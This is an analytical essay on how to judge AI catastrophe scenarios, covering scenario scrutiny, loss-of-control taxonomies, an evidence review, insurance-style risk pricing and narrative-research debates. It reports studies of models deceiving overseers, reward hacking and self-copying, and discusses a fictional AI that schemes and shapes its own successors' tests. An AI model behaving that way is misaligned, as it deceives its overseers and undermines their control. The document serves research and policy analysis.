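Scenario planners usually write several futures and test a policy in each. The AI Futures Project proposes that anyone recommending a policy for advanced AI should instead try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. It calls this "scenario scrutiny" and expects many proposals to fail the test.

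Some proposals fail because they have hardly any content. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" leaves the writer to decide which countries take part, who votes and on what. Others stop too early. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, but if it wins by a year, the writer has to decide what it does with that year. It could, for example, sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology or wait for China to catch up. Retraining schemes rely on AI leaving other jobs for people to move into, as earlier machines did. In a story where AI does all office work and then solves robotics, those jobs disappear too.

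A proposal can also address the wrong part of the problem. The AI Futures Project gives the example of laws that make AI companies liable for damage. In AI 2027, a Chinese competitor is only two months behind OpenBrain, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4. The project accepts that liability could matter more in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. It suggests that supporters of such a measure ask how much they had to change their usual picture of the future before the measure made a difference.

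The exercise also exposed a mistake in the project's plans. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before anyone built a superhuman coder. When the team wrote this down, it noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and then moved verification technology up its list of current priorities.

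Readers objected to the assumption that everyone follows their incentives. One said it was useless for leaders like Donald Trump because they act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan counts as weaker if it depends on a major actor going against its own interests, but that a planner may argue that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario assumes somebody has the authority to pause, inspect or enforce. More detail about the pause won't help if nobody has that authority.

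The project compares scenario scrutiny to a city asking builders for a blueprint. The city can reasonably reject a firm that has no blueprint, though having one isn't enough to win the contract. Scenario scrutiny may be a weaker test than this comparison suggests, because a blueprint has to be consistent with the laws of physics, while a good writer can probably invent a believable scenario in which quite a bad policy succeeds.

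In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own scenario, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It proposes slowing AI down so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and says that superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains its main rule in *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, but every other country has to behave believably and will thwart America when it benefits from doing so.

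The treatment of cheating shows what this rule can achieve. In the story, the United States and China track down the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The story assumes that China hides as many chips as it can. It estimates that inspectors would still find 98.5 percent, and that China would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage from the remaining 1.5 percent. The two countries therefore can't rely on the agreement indefinitely, and have to use the time to make advanced AI safe before the hidden project succeeds.

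AI 2040 exempts the American government from the test that the project recommends to everyone else. A reader of the announcement noticed that, as a result, Washington never considers taking over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to. Alexander concedes that readers may doubt where the political will comes from. The authors answer that trustworthy AI forecasters would advise voters and politicians. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the authors overly optimistic, "but not crazy", and added that a scenario without unlikely events would be even less likely.

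Alexander recommends that voters use AI 2040 as a "floor" by asking whether a politician's proposal, such as a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, would lead to an outcome as good as the one it describes. This is a fair question about the proposal's goal but a less fair way to compare plans, since the politician's plan has to get through Congress and the one in AI 2040 doesn't.

### Collecting scenarios and grading the evidence

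Other researchers work with existing stories. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. They were trying to settle what "loss of control" means. Definitions differ on whether it requires a superintelligence or only a sufficiently capable machine, and on whether it has to be permanent. An official who has to report a loss of control needs to know whether a particular incident counts.

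Stix and her co-authors placed each scenario on a graph by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop. They then divided the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and the damage stays below the level at which the US government's risk assessment treats an event as national.
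- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as it can be, as in human extinction.

This helps in deciding what to prepare for, because an emergency plan can help with a bounded event but not after extinction. The positions on the graph are rough. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, on scales from 0 to 100 that they describe as arbitrary. They left out the gradual loss of human influence because it was too uncertain to place. They also did not estimate how likely any scenario is, and a scenario's appearance in the literature does not show that it is likely.

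Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, listed eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself to other computers. They then reviewed 19 recent studies that tested AI systems for these properties to judge how good the evidence is. Three team members independently rated each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote.

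Suppose an experiment finds that a model lies to its overseers. The raters ask whether the experiment really measures deception, since the model may only be repeating a pattern from its training data, whether it covers deception in general or one narrow kind, and whether the same thing would happen outside the laboratory. They rate the study on each question as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" makes the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the property is rated "weakly plausible" if most ratings are "caution" and "highly plausible" if most are "reasonable". If researchers test for the property and don't find it, the same method can rate it weakly or highly implausible.

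Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Two studies agreed on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The evidence on models copying themselves was speculative, because one study supported it and another contradicted it. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was rated weakly implausible, but stricter scoring made it highly implausible and more generous scoring could have made it weakly plausible.

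Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be weakly plausible too. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the studies found what they tested for, though in artificial settings. This may partly be a result of selection, since Uuk and colleagues looked for influential studies, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

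Researchers may be unable to achieve a better grade for the most dangerous abilities. To show that an AI can spread across the internet and resist removal, they would have to let one try. Uuk and his co-authors therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk. They also warn that the studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

The review has two further gaps as a check on a story like AI 2027. It grades each property separately and does not work out how they combine, so it can support individual steps of a takeover but not the whole sequence. It also excludes cases in which people hand decisions over to AI because they trust it or have to compete, which is how the AIs in AI 2027 gain much of their power.

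### Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters

A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on prevention needs cost figures to compare, and neither a map of scenarios nor a grade for evidence provides them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce them. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied drug regulation, contrasts AI with medicine. A company worried that a new drug may cause liver damage knows what liver damage is and what it costs, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody has a full list of what could go wrong.

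The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on past losses sees only the ones that have happened. She may also fall for what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. Writing a new scenario turns an unimagined catastrophe into an imagined one, and experts can then estimate it. Carpenter and his co-authors call the whole process "dark speculation":

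1. A team of writers produces one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The organisers add up the estimates and publish them with the story.
5. The writers begin another story.

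The model for this is an exercise in the American terrorism insurance programme. The government sends insurers a precise description of an imaginary attack, giving the time, place and area affected, and asks what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but the insurers can look up which of their customers are in the area. The exercise mainly covers losses and doesn't include an estimate of how likely the attack is. Carpenter's underwriters would also have to estimate that probability, which is much harder.

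A story for this purpose has to state who or what acts, whether people, machines or nature, and how each event leads to the next, without skipping an important step. The paper also calls for stories with a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In AI 2027, the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 would qualify. Once the writers have identified a turning point, a government can look for a way to intervene there, and the underwriters can price the story again with that measure in place.

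The underlying formula comes from insurance. Over a period t, the total loss is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes of a certain kind happen λ times a year on average, and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The total expected loss per year is the sum of the expected losses from each kind of catastrophe. The figures below are invented.

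| Kind of event | Times per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computer outage caused by AI (has happened) | 0.5 | $400 million | $200 million |
| Collapse of a payment system (imagined) | 0.01 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| AI out of control in several data centres (imagined) | 0.002 | $300 billion | $600 million |
| Total | | | $1.3 billion |

An analyst who looks only at past events would expect to lose $200 million a year. The paper recognizes that she may notice some of the imagined risk on her own. If she notices a quarter of it, her estimate rises to $475 million, which is still $825 million too low. The table can also help decide which safeguards to buy. An emergency shutdown system that costs $100 million a year and halves the frequency of the last event is worth buying because it cuts average losses by $300 million a year.

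Losses vary widely from year to year around this average. In most years neither of the imagined events happens, and in a very bad year one of them costs $50 billion or $300 billion. Even if every event cost its average, the standard deviation of the yearly total would be about $14 billion, eleven times the expected loss. An insurer that set aside $1.3 billion a year would be ruined the first time the payment system collapsed.

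Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters mainly because writers may frighten themselves. Suppose the writers double the loss in the data-centre story to $600 billion. If they also set the probability and leave it at 0.002, the expected loss doubles to $1.2 billion. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can ask whether a disaster that large is less likely. If they cut the probability to a quarter, to 0.0005, the expected loss falls to $300 million. One inflated estimate can matter a lot, especially in the early rounds, if it pushes the total above the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology.

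The separation should also help the writers, who can explore a strange idea without having to defend its probability. For AI 2027, though, largely the same people wrote the story and judged how likely it was, apart from FutureSearch's estimates.

Separating the writers from the underwriters works only if the underwriters are calmer. Carpenter and his co-authors admit that if the underwriters are just as anxious, someone who ignored the whole exercise could end up with a better estimate. They also assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses cancel out on average, so that the errors make the total less certain but don't push it up or down. But insurers who learned about AI from the same few sources could all be wrong in the same direction. If the true frequency of the data-centre event were 0.02 and not 0.002, its expected loss would be $6 billion a year, and it might take decades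 of experience to find out.

The conjunction rule causes another difficulty. A precise story helps an underwriter estimate the damage, which is the paper's reason for preferring detailed narratives to the vague questions common on prediction markets. But a catastrophe on a particular Tuesday in a particular city has a probability close to zero. To get a meaningful total, the underwriters have to price whole classes of similar events, and the classes must not overlap or some losses will be counted twice. The choice of how wide to make each class may affect the total as much as the underwriting does.

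The paper's basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although a power grid failure could soon bring down the financial system. The paper says the model can be adapted to account for this. A misaligned AI might also read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them. For this problem, the paper tentatively suggests keeping some scenarios secret, which would also make it harder for outsiders to check the work. Finally, a long list of scenarios may make a team overconfident about disasters it has not imagined.

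*Dark Speculation* is a theoretical paper and reports no trial. It says that the best way to find out whether the process is useless is to try it. A trial could start with common and fairly cheap failures, such as outages at companies that rely on AI agents. Within a few years, insurance claims from those failures would show whether separate underwriters estimate better than the scenario writers do. Even if the underwriters did better, that would not prove that they can price the risk of extinction.

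### Which methods anyone has validated

Nobody has validated any of these methods. To validate one, researchers would have to show that scenarios that pass its checks match later events, or lead to better decisions, more often than scenarios that fail them.

| Method | What it produces | Who checks it | Standard | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Short future histories | Other participants | Nobody still objects to the realism | One descendant, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a good record |
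| Role-play | A played-out story and lessons from it | Opposing players and facilitators | Each move suits the role and the rules | Facilitators have compared games with one another, not with events |
| Planning sets | Several contrasting futures | Experts, then officials | Plausible, varied and useful for testing policies | No |
| Scenarios by language models | Many short stories | Members of the public | Ratings for plausibility and harm | Only what people think of them |
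| Scenario scrutiny | A story in which a policy succeeds | The policy's author and readers | Actors follow their incentives and the plan deals with the main problem | No |
| Map of published scenarios | Degrees of loss of control | The researchers themselves | Severity and persistence | No |
| Evidence review | A grade for each dangerous property | Three raters | Validity of the experiments | Only how far the grades change with stricter or looser scoring |
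| Dark speculation | Expected losses | Separate underwriters | Frequency and cost | No |

The dated scenarios by Kokotajlo and his colleagues have the best record, because readers can compare them with events. But with two scenarios that share a lead author, readers can't tell whether the method works or the author is unusually good at it. Kokotajlo says dozens of people could have written *What 2026 Looks Like* equally well but were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If some of them also wrote dated scenarios, readers could tell which explanation is right.

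## How qualitative researchers judge stories, and what their critics say

Qualitative researchers have argued for decades about how to judge stories that nobody can test against later events. They study people through interviews, observation and personal documents rather than statistics. Some of them treat stories as a way of knowing, and a few publish their own fiction as research. Others think these colleagues admire stories when they should be analysing them. *Life Story Talk* traces doubts about the validity of life stories to the 1930s, when researchers were debating a famous study, *The Polish Peasant*.

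### Why a story might count as knowledge

Jean Clandinin and Michael Connelly, two Canadian education researchers, spent several years observing an inner-city school in Toronto and its principal, Phil Bingham. *Narrative and Story in Practice and Research* (Clandinin and Connelly, 1989) describes a staff meeting in February 1983. Some teachers wanted to hold a dance for friends of the school, but Phil talked about a spring festival that a committee at a nearby housing development was planning. The researchers were surprised that he had not supported his own staff, and tried to work out why.

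Clandinin and Connelly found an answer in the stories Phil told about himself. He was the son of Irish immigrants and had gone to school in a mostly Jewish neighbourhood, where older pupils once caught him and another boy and put them in a blanket. His family spent summers on Toronto Island, a small community where he later lived and taught. They concluded that an "image of community" ran through his life and work. Phil thought a school should serve the people around it, so he preferred a festival that belonged to them.

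Clandinin and Connelly think that experience has the shape of a story even before anyone tells it. A person lives each moment with memories of what came before and expectations of what comes next. Phil ran the school partly by reviving the communities he remembered and partly by aiming at one that did not exist yet. People who retell their lives differently may also begin to act differently, which the two researchers call "restorying". On this view, a researcher who strips away the story to get at the facts loses much of what she set out to study. They complain that research on expert teachers does this when it reduces an expert to a list of skills for others to copy.

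Some sociologists object that research on education should start from social structures, and critics of biography call an interest in one person's history narcissistic. Clandinin and Connelly answer with an example from the philosopher John Dewey. A baby babbles on its own, but it learns what its sounds mean from how its mother responds. Phil's story is likewise his own, but it also contains some of the history of immigration to Toronto and of the city's schools. They consider their version of it tentative, like every narrative, and write that the people who tell a story could have told it differently.

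In *Heard any really good stories lately?*, Doyle goes further and argues that we can know teaching only through story. That seems too strong, since a school can test how many of its pupils have learned to read, though test scores would not explain why Phil preferred the festival.

### The standards they proposed

A researcher can't run Phil's life again under different conditions, so the usual scientific tests fit his story badly. Connelly and Clandinin looked for other standards in *Stories of Experience and Narrative Inquiry* (1990). The best known is verisimilitude, which means seeming true to life, whether or not the events happened. Loh (2013), in *Inquiry into Issues of Trustworthiness and Quality in Narrative Studies*, quotes a later book by the pair that lists three criteria: apparency (roughly, how readily a reader recognises what the account describes), verisimilitude, and transferability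 (whether it sheds light on other settings). Connelly and Clandinin also want readers to try believing the account and, by doing so, to see other ways of telling their own stories.

Loh, who was studying new teachers in Singapore, found this insufficient. He asked what would happen to his findings if a teacher had embellished a story or made it up. At a meeting with education researchers, an education ministry official had asked what stories ultimately prove.

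The sociologist Laurel Richardson proposed a fuller list of five criteria in 2000. She asked whether a text adds to our understanding of social life, whether it succeeds as a piece of writing, whether the author has examined their own part in it, whether it moves the reader to feel, think or act, and whether it gives a credible sense of a lived reality.

In 2010 Sarah Tracy, who studies communication, published eight criteria that she hoped qualitative researchers of every school could accept:

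- a worthy topic, meaning one that is relevant, timely or interesting;
- rich rigour, meaning enough data, time and theory to support the claims;
- sincerity about the researcher's own biases and about what went wrong;
- credibility, which comes from concrete detail, several kinds of evidence and several voices;
- resonance, or the power to move readers and speak to their own situations;
- a significant contribution to theory, practice or morals;
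- ethics, in the treatment of the people studied;
- meaningful coherence, so that the methods suit the aims and the study does what it promised.

In *Arts Based Research* (2012), Tom Barone and Elliot Eisner ask researchers who use art forms such as novels, films and plays to make work that is incisive, concise and coherent. The work should also evoke and illuminate its subject, have social significance, and be generative, meaning that it leads people to see or ask about things beyond the work itself. Patricia Leavy wrote novels based on what she had learned from interviews and teaching. In *Fiction as Research Practice* (2013), she judges such novels by whether they create a believable world and portray people sensitively enough for readers to feel empathy. She also considers their structure, style, room for ambiguity and substantive contribution. A chapter in *Discourses we live within*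 describes a more modest use of fiction, in which trainee teachers write factual accounts of their experiences and then stories and poems, to see those experiences from new perspectives.

Loh prefers an older list, from Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba's *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They replaced the standard scientific tests with four that they thought suited qualitative work. Credibility replaces internal validity, transferability generalizing to other cases, dependability reliability, and confirmability objectivity. They recommended that researchers meet these tests by staying in the field for a long time, comparing several sources, looking for cases that don't fit, and showing the account to the people it describes. They also recommended having an auditor check whether the data support the conclusions.

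The table groups these criteria by whether they concern an account's truth, how skillfully it is made, or its effect on readers. The grouping is approximate and does not come from the researchers.

| Proposed by | Truth | Craft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connelly and Clandinin | Transferability | Apparency, verisimilitude | New ways for readers to tell their own stories |
| Richardson | Contribution to understanding, self-examination | Literary merit, credible sense of reality | Impact |
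| Tracy | Rigour, sincerity, credibility | Coherence | Resonance, significant contribution |
| Barone and Eisner | None | Incisiveness, concision, coherence | Generativity, social significance, evocation and illumination |
| Leavy | Substance | Believable world, structure, style, ambiguity | Empathy |
| Lincoln and Guba | Credibility, transferability, dependability, confirmability | None | None |

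Tracy's requirements about ethics and a worthy topic fit none of the columns. Verisimilitude belongs under craft, even though it sounds like a test of truth, because a novelist who invents everything can achieve it. AI Impacts relied on something close to it when participants revised their vignettes until nobody objected to the realism. Barone and Eisner deliberately have no test of truth, because they wanted arts-based research to raise questions and unsettle what people take for granted, and a story can do that without being accurate.

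Loh concludes that verisimilitude is not enough and that narrative researchers should also adopt Lincoln and Guba's criteria. He argues partly that qualitative researchers already cite these criteria more than any others, so studies that follow them will be accepted more easily. This is sensible advice for a young researcher who needs a job, but agreement among researchers doesn't show that the checks catch false accounts. Phil could read the finished story and say whether he recognised himself in it, but he might accept a flattering mistake. Lincoln and Guba doubted that anyone would find perfect criteria.

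### Stories as performances

In *Kundera's Immortality* (1997), the sociologists Paul Atkinson and David Silverman attack an assumption that many of these researchers share, that someone who talks freely about her life gives a listener access to her inner self. They point out that people learn how to talk about themselves. For example, on a BBC radio programme, Anthony Clare invited celebrities to sit in "the psychiatrist's chair" and talk about their private lives. He asked guest after guest about much the same things, such as their parents, their work and the sources of their self-esteem. The guests had often told the stories before, and listeners knew roughly what a confession should contain. Guest and host used these familiar elements to construct the private self that the interview seemed to reveal.

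Atkinson and Silverman call a culture that relies on interviews the "interview society", and they think researchers have absorbed its values. In their view, a sociologist who treats a personal story as especially authentic makes the same assumption as a chat-show host. They want sociologists to study how people construct a self by telling stories, including which conventions they use.

One of their examples is the English poet Thomas Chatterton, who passed off his own verses as medieval and died of arsenic poisoning in 1770. In 1856 Henry Wallis painted him lying gracefully across his bed, with the writer George Meredith as the model. The painting made Chatterton a lasting symbol of the Romantic artist too sensitive for the world. In Peter Ackroyd's novel *Chatterton*, the poet takes the poison by accident and dies messily and in great pain. Ackroyd's version is also invented, but it makes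 it easier to see that Wallis was following a convention.

The criticism also fits Phil Bingham's story. In July 1983 Clandinin and Connelly remarked to him that he was a community-oriented principal. "It all goes back to my family," he replied, and to his early life on the Island. Atkinson and Silverman describe this as a convention of life stories, in which people like to show the lasting effects of early experiences and important people. Phil may have been right about himself, but he was giving a kind of explanation he had learned from his culture, and the researchers had just suggested the theme.

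Atkinson and Silverman add that accounts of a life, whether they look back or ahead, are "always pastiche", by which they mean that people piece them together from whatever material they have. A young doctor describing the career she expects is therefore doing much the same thing as a retired doctor describing the career she had.

Researchers can accept these criticisms and still study stories. In *Narrative turn or blind alley?* (1997), Atkinson endorsed narrative research and rejected only the idea that narratives give privileged access to experience. Atkinson and Delamont, in *Rescuing narrative from qualitative research* (2007), repeat that too many of their colleagues celebrate stories instead of analysing them systematically. They are also wary of autoethnography, in which researchers study their own lives, because it often leads them to use personal accounts unreflectively.

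Twelve years after his article with Silverman, Atkinson looked at research on illness and found that little had changed. *Illness Narratives Revisited* (Atkinson 2009) argues that researchers should treat a story as a speech act, meaning something a person does by speaking, such as accepting blame, claiming credit or asking for help. People do this using forms that others will recognise. One study he cites found two such forms in stories about deafness. The "wounded" story moves from order to chaos and back to order, while the "warrior" story offers a continuing struggle and a sense of belonging. Atkinson also criticises studies of parents caught up in medical scandals, in which researchers sympathised with the parents but did little to examine how the parents' stories worked. He doesn't object to the sympathy, but says it "does not substitute for social science".

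Atkinson also worries about researchers' taste. Some had rewritten an ordinary patient's account as a poem, and others had pieced fragments together into a satisfying whole. He asks what will happen to patients who give short, plain answers, since researchers who look for eloquence may take them less seriously. A judge of AI scenarios who rewards good stories could make the same mistake by preferring a less likely future when the most likely one is dull or confusing.

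Experts follow conventions as well. Delamont and Atkinson (2014), in *Narratives and accounts*, apply the same approach to scientists' stories about their discoveries.

### When a convincing story is false

The philosopher Denis Phillips argues in *Telling It Straight* (1994) that a story often, though not always, has to be true to be acceptable. Supporters of narrative research had proposed judging a story by whether it was plausible and evocative, had an engaging plot and prompted playful exploration. Phillips considers these criteria inadequate because they leave out truth.

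Whether a story has to be true depends on how it is used. Suppose a school board hears that Phil's festival brought a divided neighbourhood together, and considers paying for festivals at 20 other schools. If the neighbourhood was just as divided afterwards, the board would be wasting its money, however moving the story was. But a counsellor helping Phil decide whether to retire can still learn a lot from what he believes about his life, even if some of his memories are wrong.

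Connelly and Clandinin warned of some of these dangers themselves in 1990. They wrote that a narrative can produce an illusion of causality, because events told in order seem to lead necessarily from one to the next, especially in hindsight. They also warned about smoothing, in which the teller leaves out whatever doesn't suit the plot. One version is the Hollywood plot, where everything works out well in the end. They thought some smoothing was unavoidable, since anyone telling a story has to choose what to include. They advised researchers to watch for the stories they were not telling and to disclose the smoothing to readers.

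That advice may apply to their own account of Phil. Their notes from the staff meeting record that he had organised a multicultural festival at another school and that it had made $1,900. He also sat on the committee planning the new festival, and its members wanted to improve the housing development's bad reputation in the press. Any of these facts could explain why he preferred the festival to the dance. Clandinin and Connelly report them but build their interpretation around his sense of community, which makes a better story. His childhood on the Island came before the festival, but that doesn't show that it caused his choice, and the researchers can't observe what he would have chosen if he had grown up elsewhere.

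They are open about how they reached their interpretation. They began with behaviour that looked inconsistent and looked for an underlying unity that would explain it. But people are sometimes just inconsistent, and researchers who look for unity will probably find some in almost anybody.

### What the defenders answer

Arthur Frank, a sociologist who had written about his own serious illnesses, replied to the critics in 2000. He accepted that stories don't give direct access to an authentic self, but said that people tell them for a different reason. A sick person tells a story to someone and wants that person to respond. An analyst who treats the story as a specimen is not in the listener's position, and may miss why the person told it.

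Arthur Bochner's reply, *Narrative's Virtues* (2001), was angrier. He argued that the critics relied on an idealised and discredited picture of scientific inquiry and recognised only one kind of sociology. He also suspected them of resisting the work's moral and therapeutic aims. In his view, social science has room both for analysing stories and for using them to help people live with loss.

The psychologist Donald Polkinghorne conceded more than either of them. In *Validity Issues in Narrative Research* (2007), he listed reasons a story may differ from the experience behind it. Language can't capture everything a person lived through, and she isn't aware of all of it. She may also hold things back to make a good impression, and the interviewer influences what she says. He still thought researchers could make valid claims, as long as they were clear about what they were claiming. Narrative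 researchers usually want to find out what events meant to a person, and less often whether they happened as she describes. They then have to argue for their interpretation with evidence from the story, and readers decide how well the evidence supports it. Loh quotes his view that validity is "a function of intersubjective judgements".

Frank and Bochner are right that a story can have a purpose other than supplying evidence. A doctor who responds to a frightened patient's story by identifying its genre has failed her. Atkinson and Silverman accept this, and call the duty of powerful people to listen "clearly important". They deny only that this duty gives researchers a method. Bochner doesn't answer that objection by questioning his critics' motives, because people with bad motives can still be right about evidence.

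The critics' argument is weaker if anyone takes it to mean that a conventional story is false. A man who says he drinks because his father drank is using a very familiar plot, but he may be right. Recognizing the plot removes one reason to believe him, the impression that his words come straight from his experience, but it doesn't give us a reason to think he is wrong. An analyst who says the man is seeking sympathy or avoiding blame is offering her own interpretation, which needs evidence as much as his does.

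Polkinghorne's position is the strongest, but only if everyone keeps in mind which claim the researcher is making. Griffiths, who has examined with a colleague how far policymakers can rely on narrative research, stresses the value of knowledge about a particular context over knowledge that applies everywhere. A minister can learn from Phil's story how a rule looks to someone inside one school. If she wants to know whether the rule works across the country, Phillips's objection applies and she needs other evidence.

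### Four questions for an AI scenario

None of these researchers was writing about AI catastrophe, so the use made of their dispute here is a new application, and they might not accept it. Four questions follow from it that a reader can put to a scenario:

1. Which conventions of the genre shape the plot?
2. What did the writer smooth out?
3. Where does one event merely follow another, without the writer showing that the first caused the second?
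4. Whose voice is missing?

The turning point of AI 2027 is short enough to test them on. In it, the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 after the researchers' memo leaks.

The episode has a concerned expert, a leaked document and a vote behind closed doors, all familiar from political thrillers. That is no reason to reject it, because people do leak documents, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he gave the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971. The reader is influenced more by a less obvious convention, which is that she knows more than the characters do. The narrator has already told her that Agent-4 is scheming, so keeping it looks reckless to her. The committee members have only the memo and the researchers' suspicions, and might reasonably wonder whether a harmless fault could explain both. An official who wants to practise for such a meeting should therefore read a version that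 leaves out what the narrator reveals about Agent-4, because deciding what to do with ambiguous evidence is the hardest part of the job.

The episode also reduces the choice to Agent-4 or a weaker model. A real committee would have other options, such as limiting Agent-4 to certain kinds of work or asking for another month of tests. It would also remember earlier warnings, and would find this one easier to dismiss if several of those had been false alarms.

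AI 2027 keeps a single company dominant, even though its writers saw that company's real rivals catching up, and this is its best-documented piece of smoothing. The committee's vote depends on that dominance. If three American companies had models about as good as Agent-4, a committee overseeing one of them could not settle the matter, and the story would need several such meetings or a law.

The third question gives a mixed result. The leak helps explain what follows, because a public outcry is a believable reason for officials to take a closer interest in the company. But the leak, the memo and the Chinese competitor all come before the vote in both endings, so none of them can explain why the committee votes one way in the race ending and the other way in the slowdown. The story wasn't written to explain this, but someone who reads only the race ending could still conclude that competition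 with China made the decision inevitable. She can check by removing one event and asking what would change, for example whether the executives would have listened to their own researchers without the leak. If the story gives her no way to answer, it has put the events in order without showing that one caused the other.

By contrast, the story gives a mechanism for how keeping Agent-4 leads to a loss of control, though a critic may doubt it. Agent-4 is doing most of the company's research, so it can influence the systems that come next and the tests that people run on them.

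The episode leaves out many voices. It takes place mostly among American executives, officials and researchers, while people elsewhere can protest but have no part in the decision. Including somebody from the Chinese laboratory could change the plot. The Chinese AI is just as disloyal as Agent-4, so that person might have found similar signs and written a similar memo. The argument for keeping Agent-4 rests on the fear that China will not stop. If officials in both countries read similar warnings in the same month, they would have a reason to talk to each other before either side voted. Qualitative researchers object to leaving out a voice partly because it is unjust to the people concerned. In a scenario, it can also lead to a mistake about what would happen, because the people left out might have acted.

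These questions apply only partly to AI 2027, because it describes an invented future. Clandinin and Connelly could take their interpretation of Phil Bingham's past back to him, and another researcher could compare it with their notes. OpenBrain's committee is fictional, so nobody can ask its members whether the account seems fair. Smoothing is also different, because a biographer leaves out things that happened, while scenario writers can leave out only things that might happen. To find out what they omitted, a reader has to look at discarded drafts, tabletop games that ended differently, or scenarios by people who disagree with them.

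Much of what we know about those omissions comes from the authors' recollections. Lifland discussed the single dominant company in an interview more than a year after publication, when events had already exposed the problem. Atkinson and Silverman would treat that interview as a performance too, since admitting a mistake that everyone can now see is a familiar way for an expert to appear honest. Lifland may simply be honest, but dated drafts would be better evidence than his memory.

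The illusion of causality also works differently. Someone who tells a story about the past knows how it ended, which makes the ending seem inevitable. The AI 2027 team say they weren't aiming for a particular ending, but they rewrote the story from the start, so from the second draft on they knew at least one way it could end. It would be hard to forget that ending when choosing which early events to include.

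Polkinghorne's distinction between what happened and what it meant to the teller is still useful for judging scenarios. AI 2027 is good evidence of what a small group of well-informed people thought could happen when they published it. It is weaker evidence of what will happen, which readers have to judge from the supplements and the group's record of predictions. One advantage of a scenario over a life story is that later events can test its dated predictions. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether any company faced a decision like OpenBrain's, whereas no later event can show whether Phil preferred the festival because of his childhood on Toronto Island.

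## Critics who read AI catastrophe stories as a product of culture and industry

Atkinson and other critics of narrative research ask which conventions a storyteller follows. Another group of critics, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, suspects that stories about AI catastrophe come from science fiction, serve the AI companies and hide the harm those companies already do. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that debates about "human versus machine" obscure questions about power. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) lists some of the conflicts that such narratives hide, including strain on electricity grids, water depletion, exploited workers and surveillance.

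AI 2027, whose lead author came from OpenAI, makes a company much like OpenAI the most important organisation in the world. A critic of this kind might ask who benefits when officials believe that.

### A satire read literally

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) traces the fear of rogue AI to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a society destroys every machine invented in the previous 271 years for fear that machines will evolve and take over. Its people argue for years about whether to spare a mangle, a device for wringing out laundry. Butler later explained that he was making fun of a bad analogy by applying Darwin's theory to things that aren't alive. But the mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in 1950, and in 1951 he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as they do in *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his wartime colleague Irving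 John Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", remarked that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

Film-makers then borrowed the idea back. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and its murderous computer, HAL, still inspires researchers. Heffernan, a professor of English, uses the critic Frank Kermode's definition of a myth as a fiction that people no longer recognise as fiction. She thinks the AI industry has turned fiction into a myth that serves an elite. She also suggests that people in the industry who sincerely fear a rogue machine have unconsciously shifted their fear onto it because they cannot admit the damage their industry does to society and the climate.

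Heffernan is right that Turing cited Butler, but the 1951 passage she quotes also contains an argument. Turing thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Someone who had never heard of Butler could make the same argument, so a critic has to say what is wrong with it. The psychological explanation could account for a groundless fear, but Heffernan would first have to show that the fear is groundless, and her main evidence is that it came from fiction.

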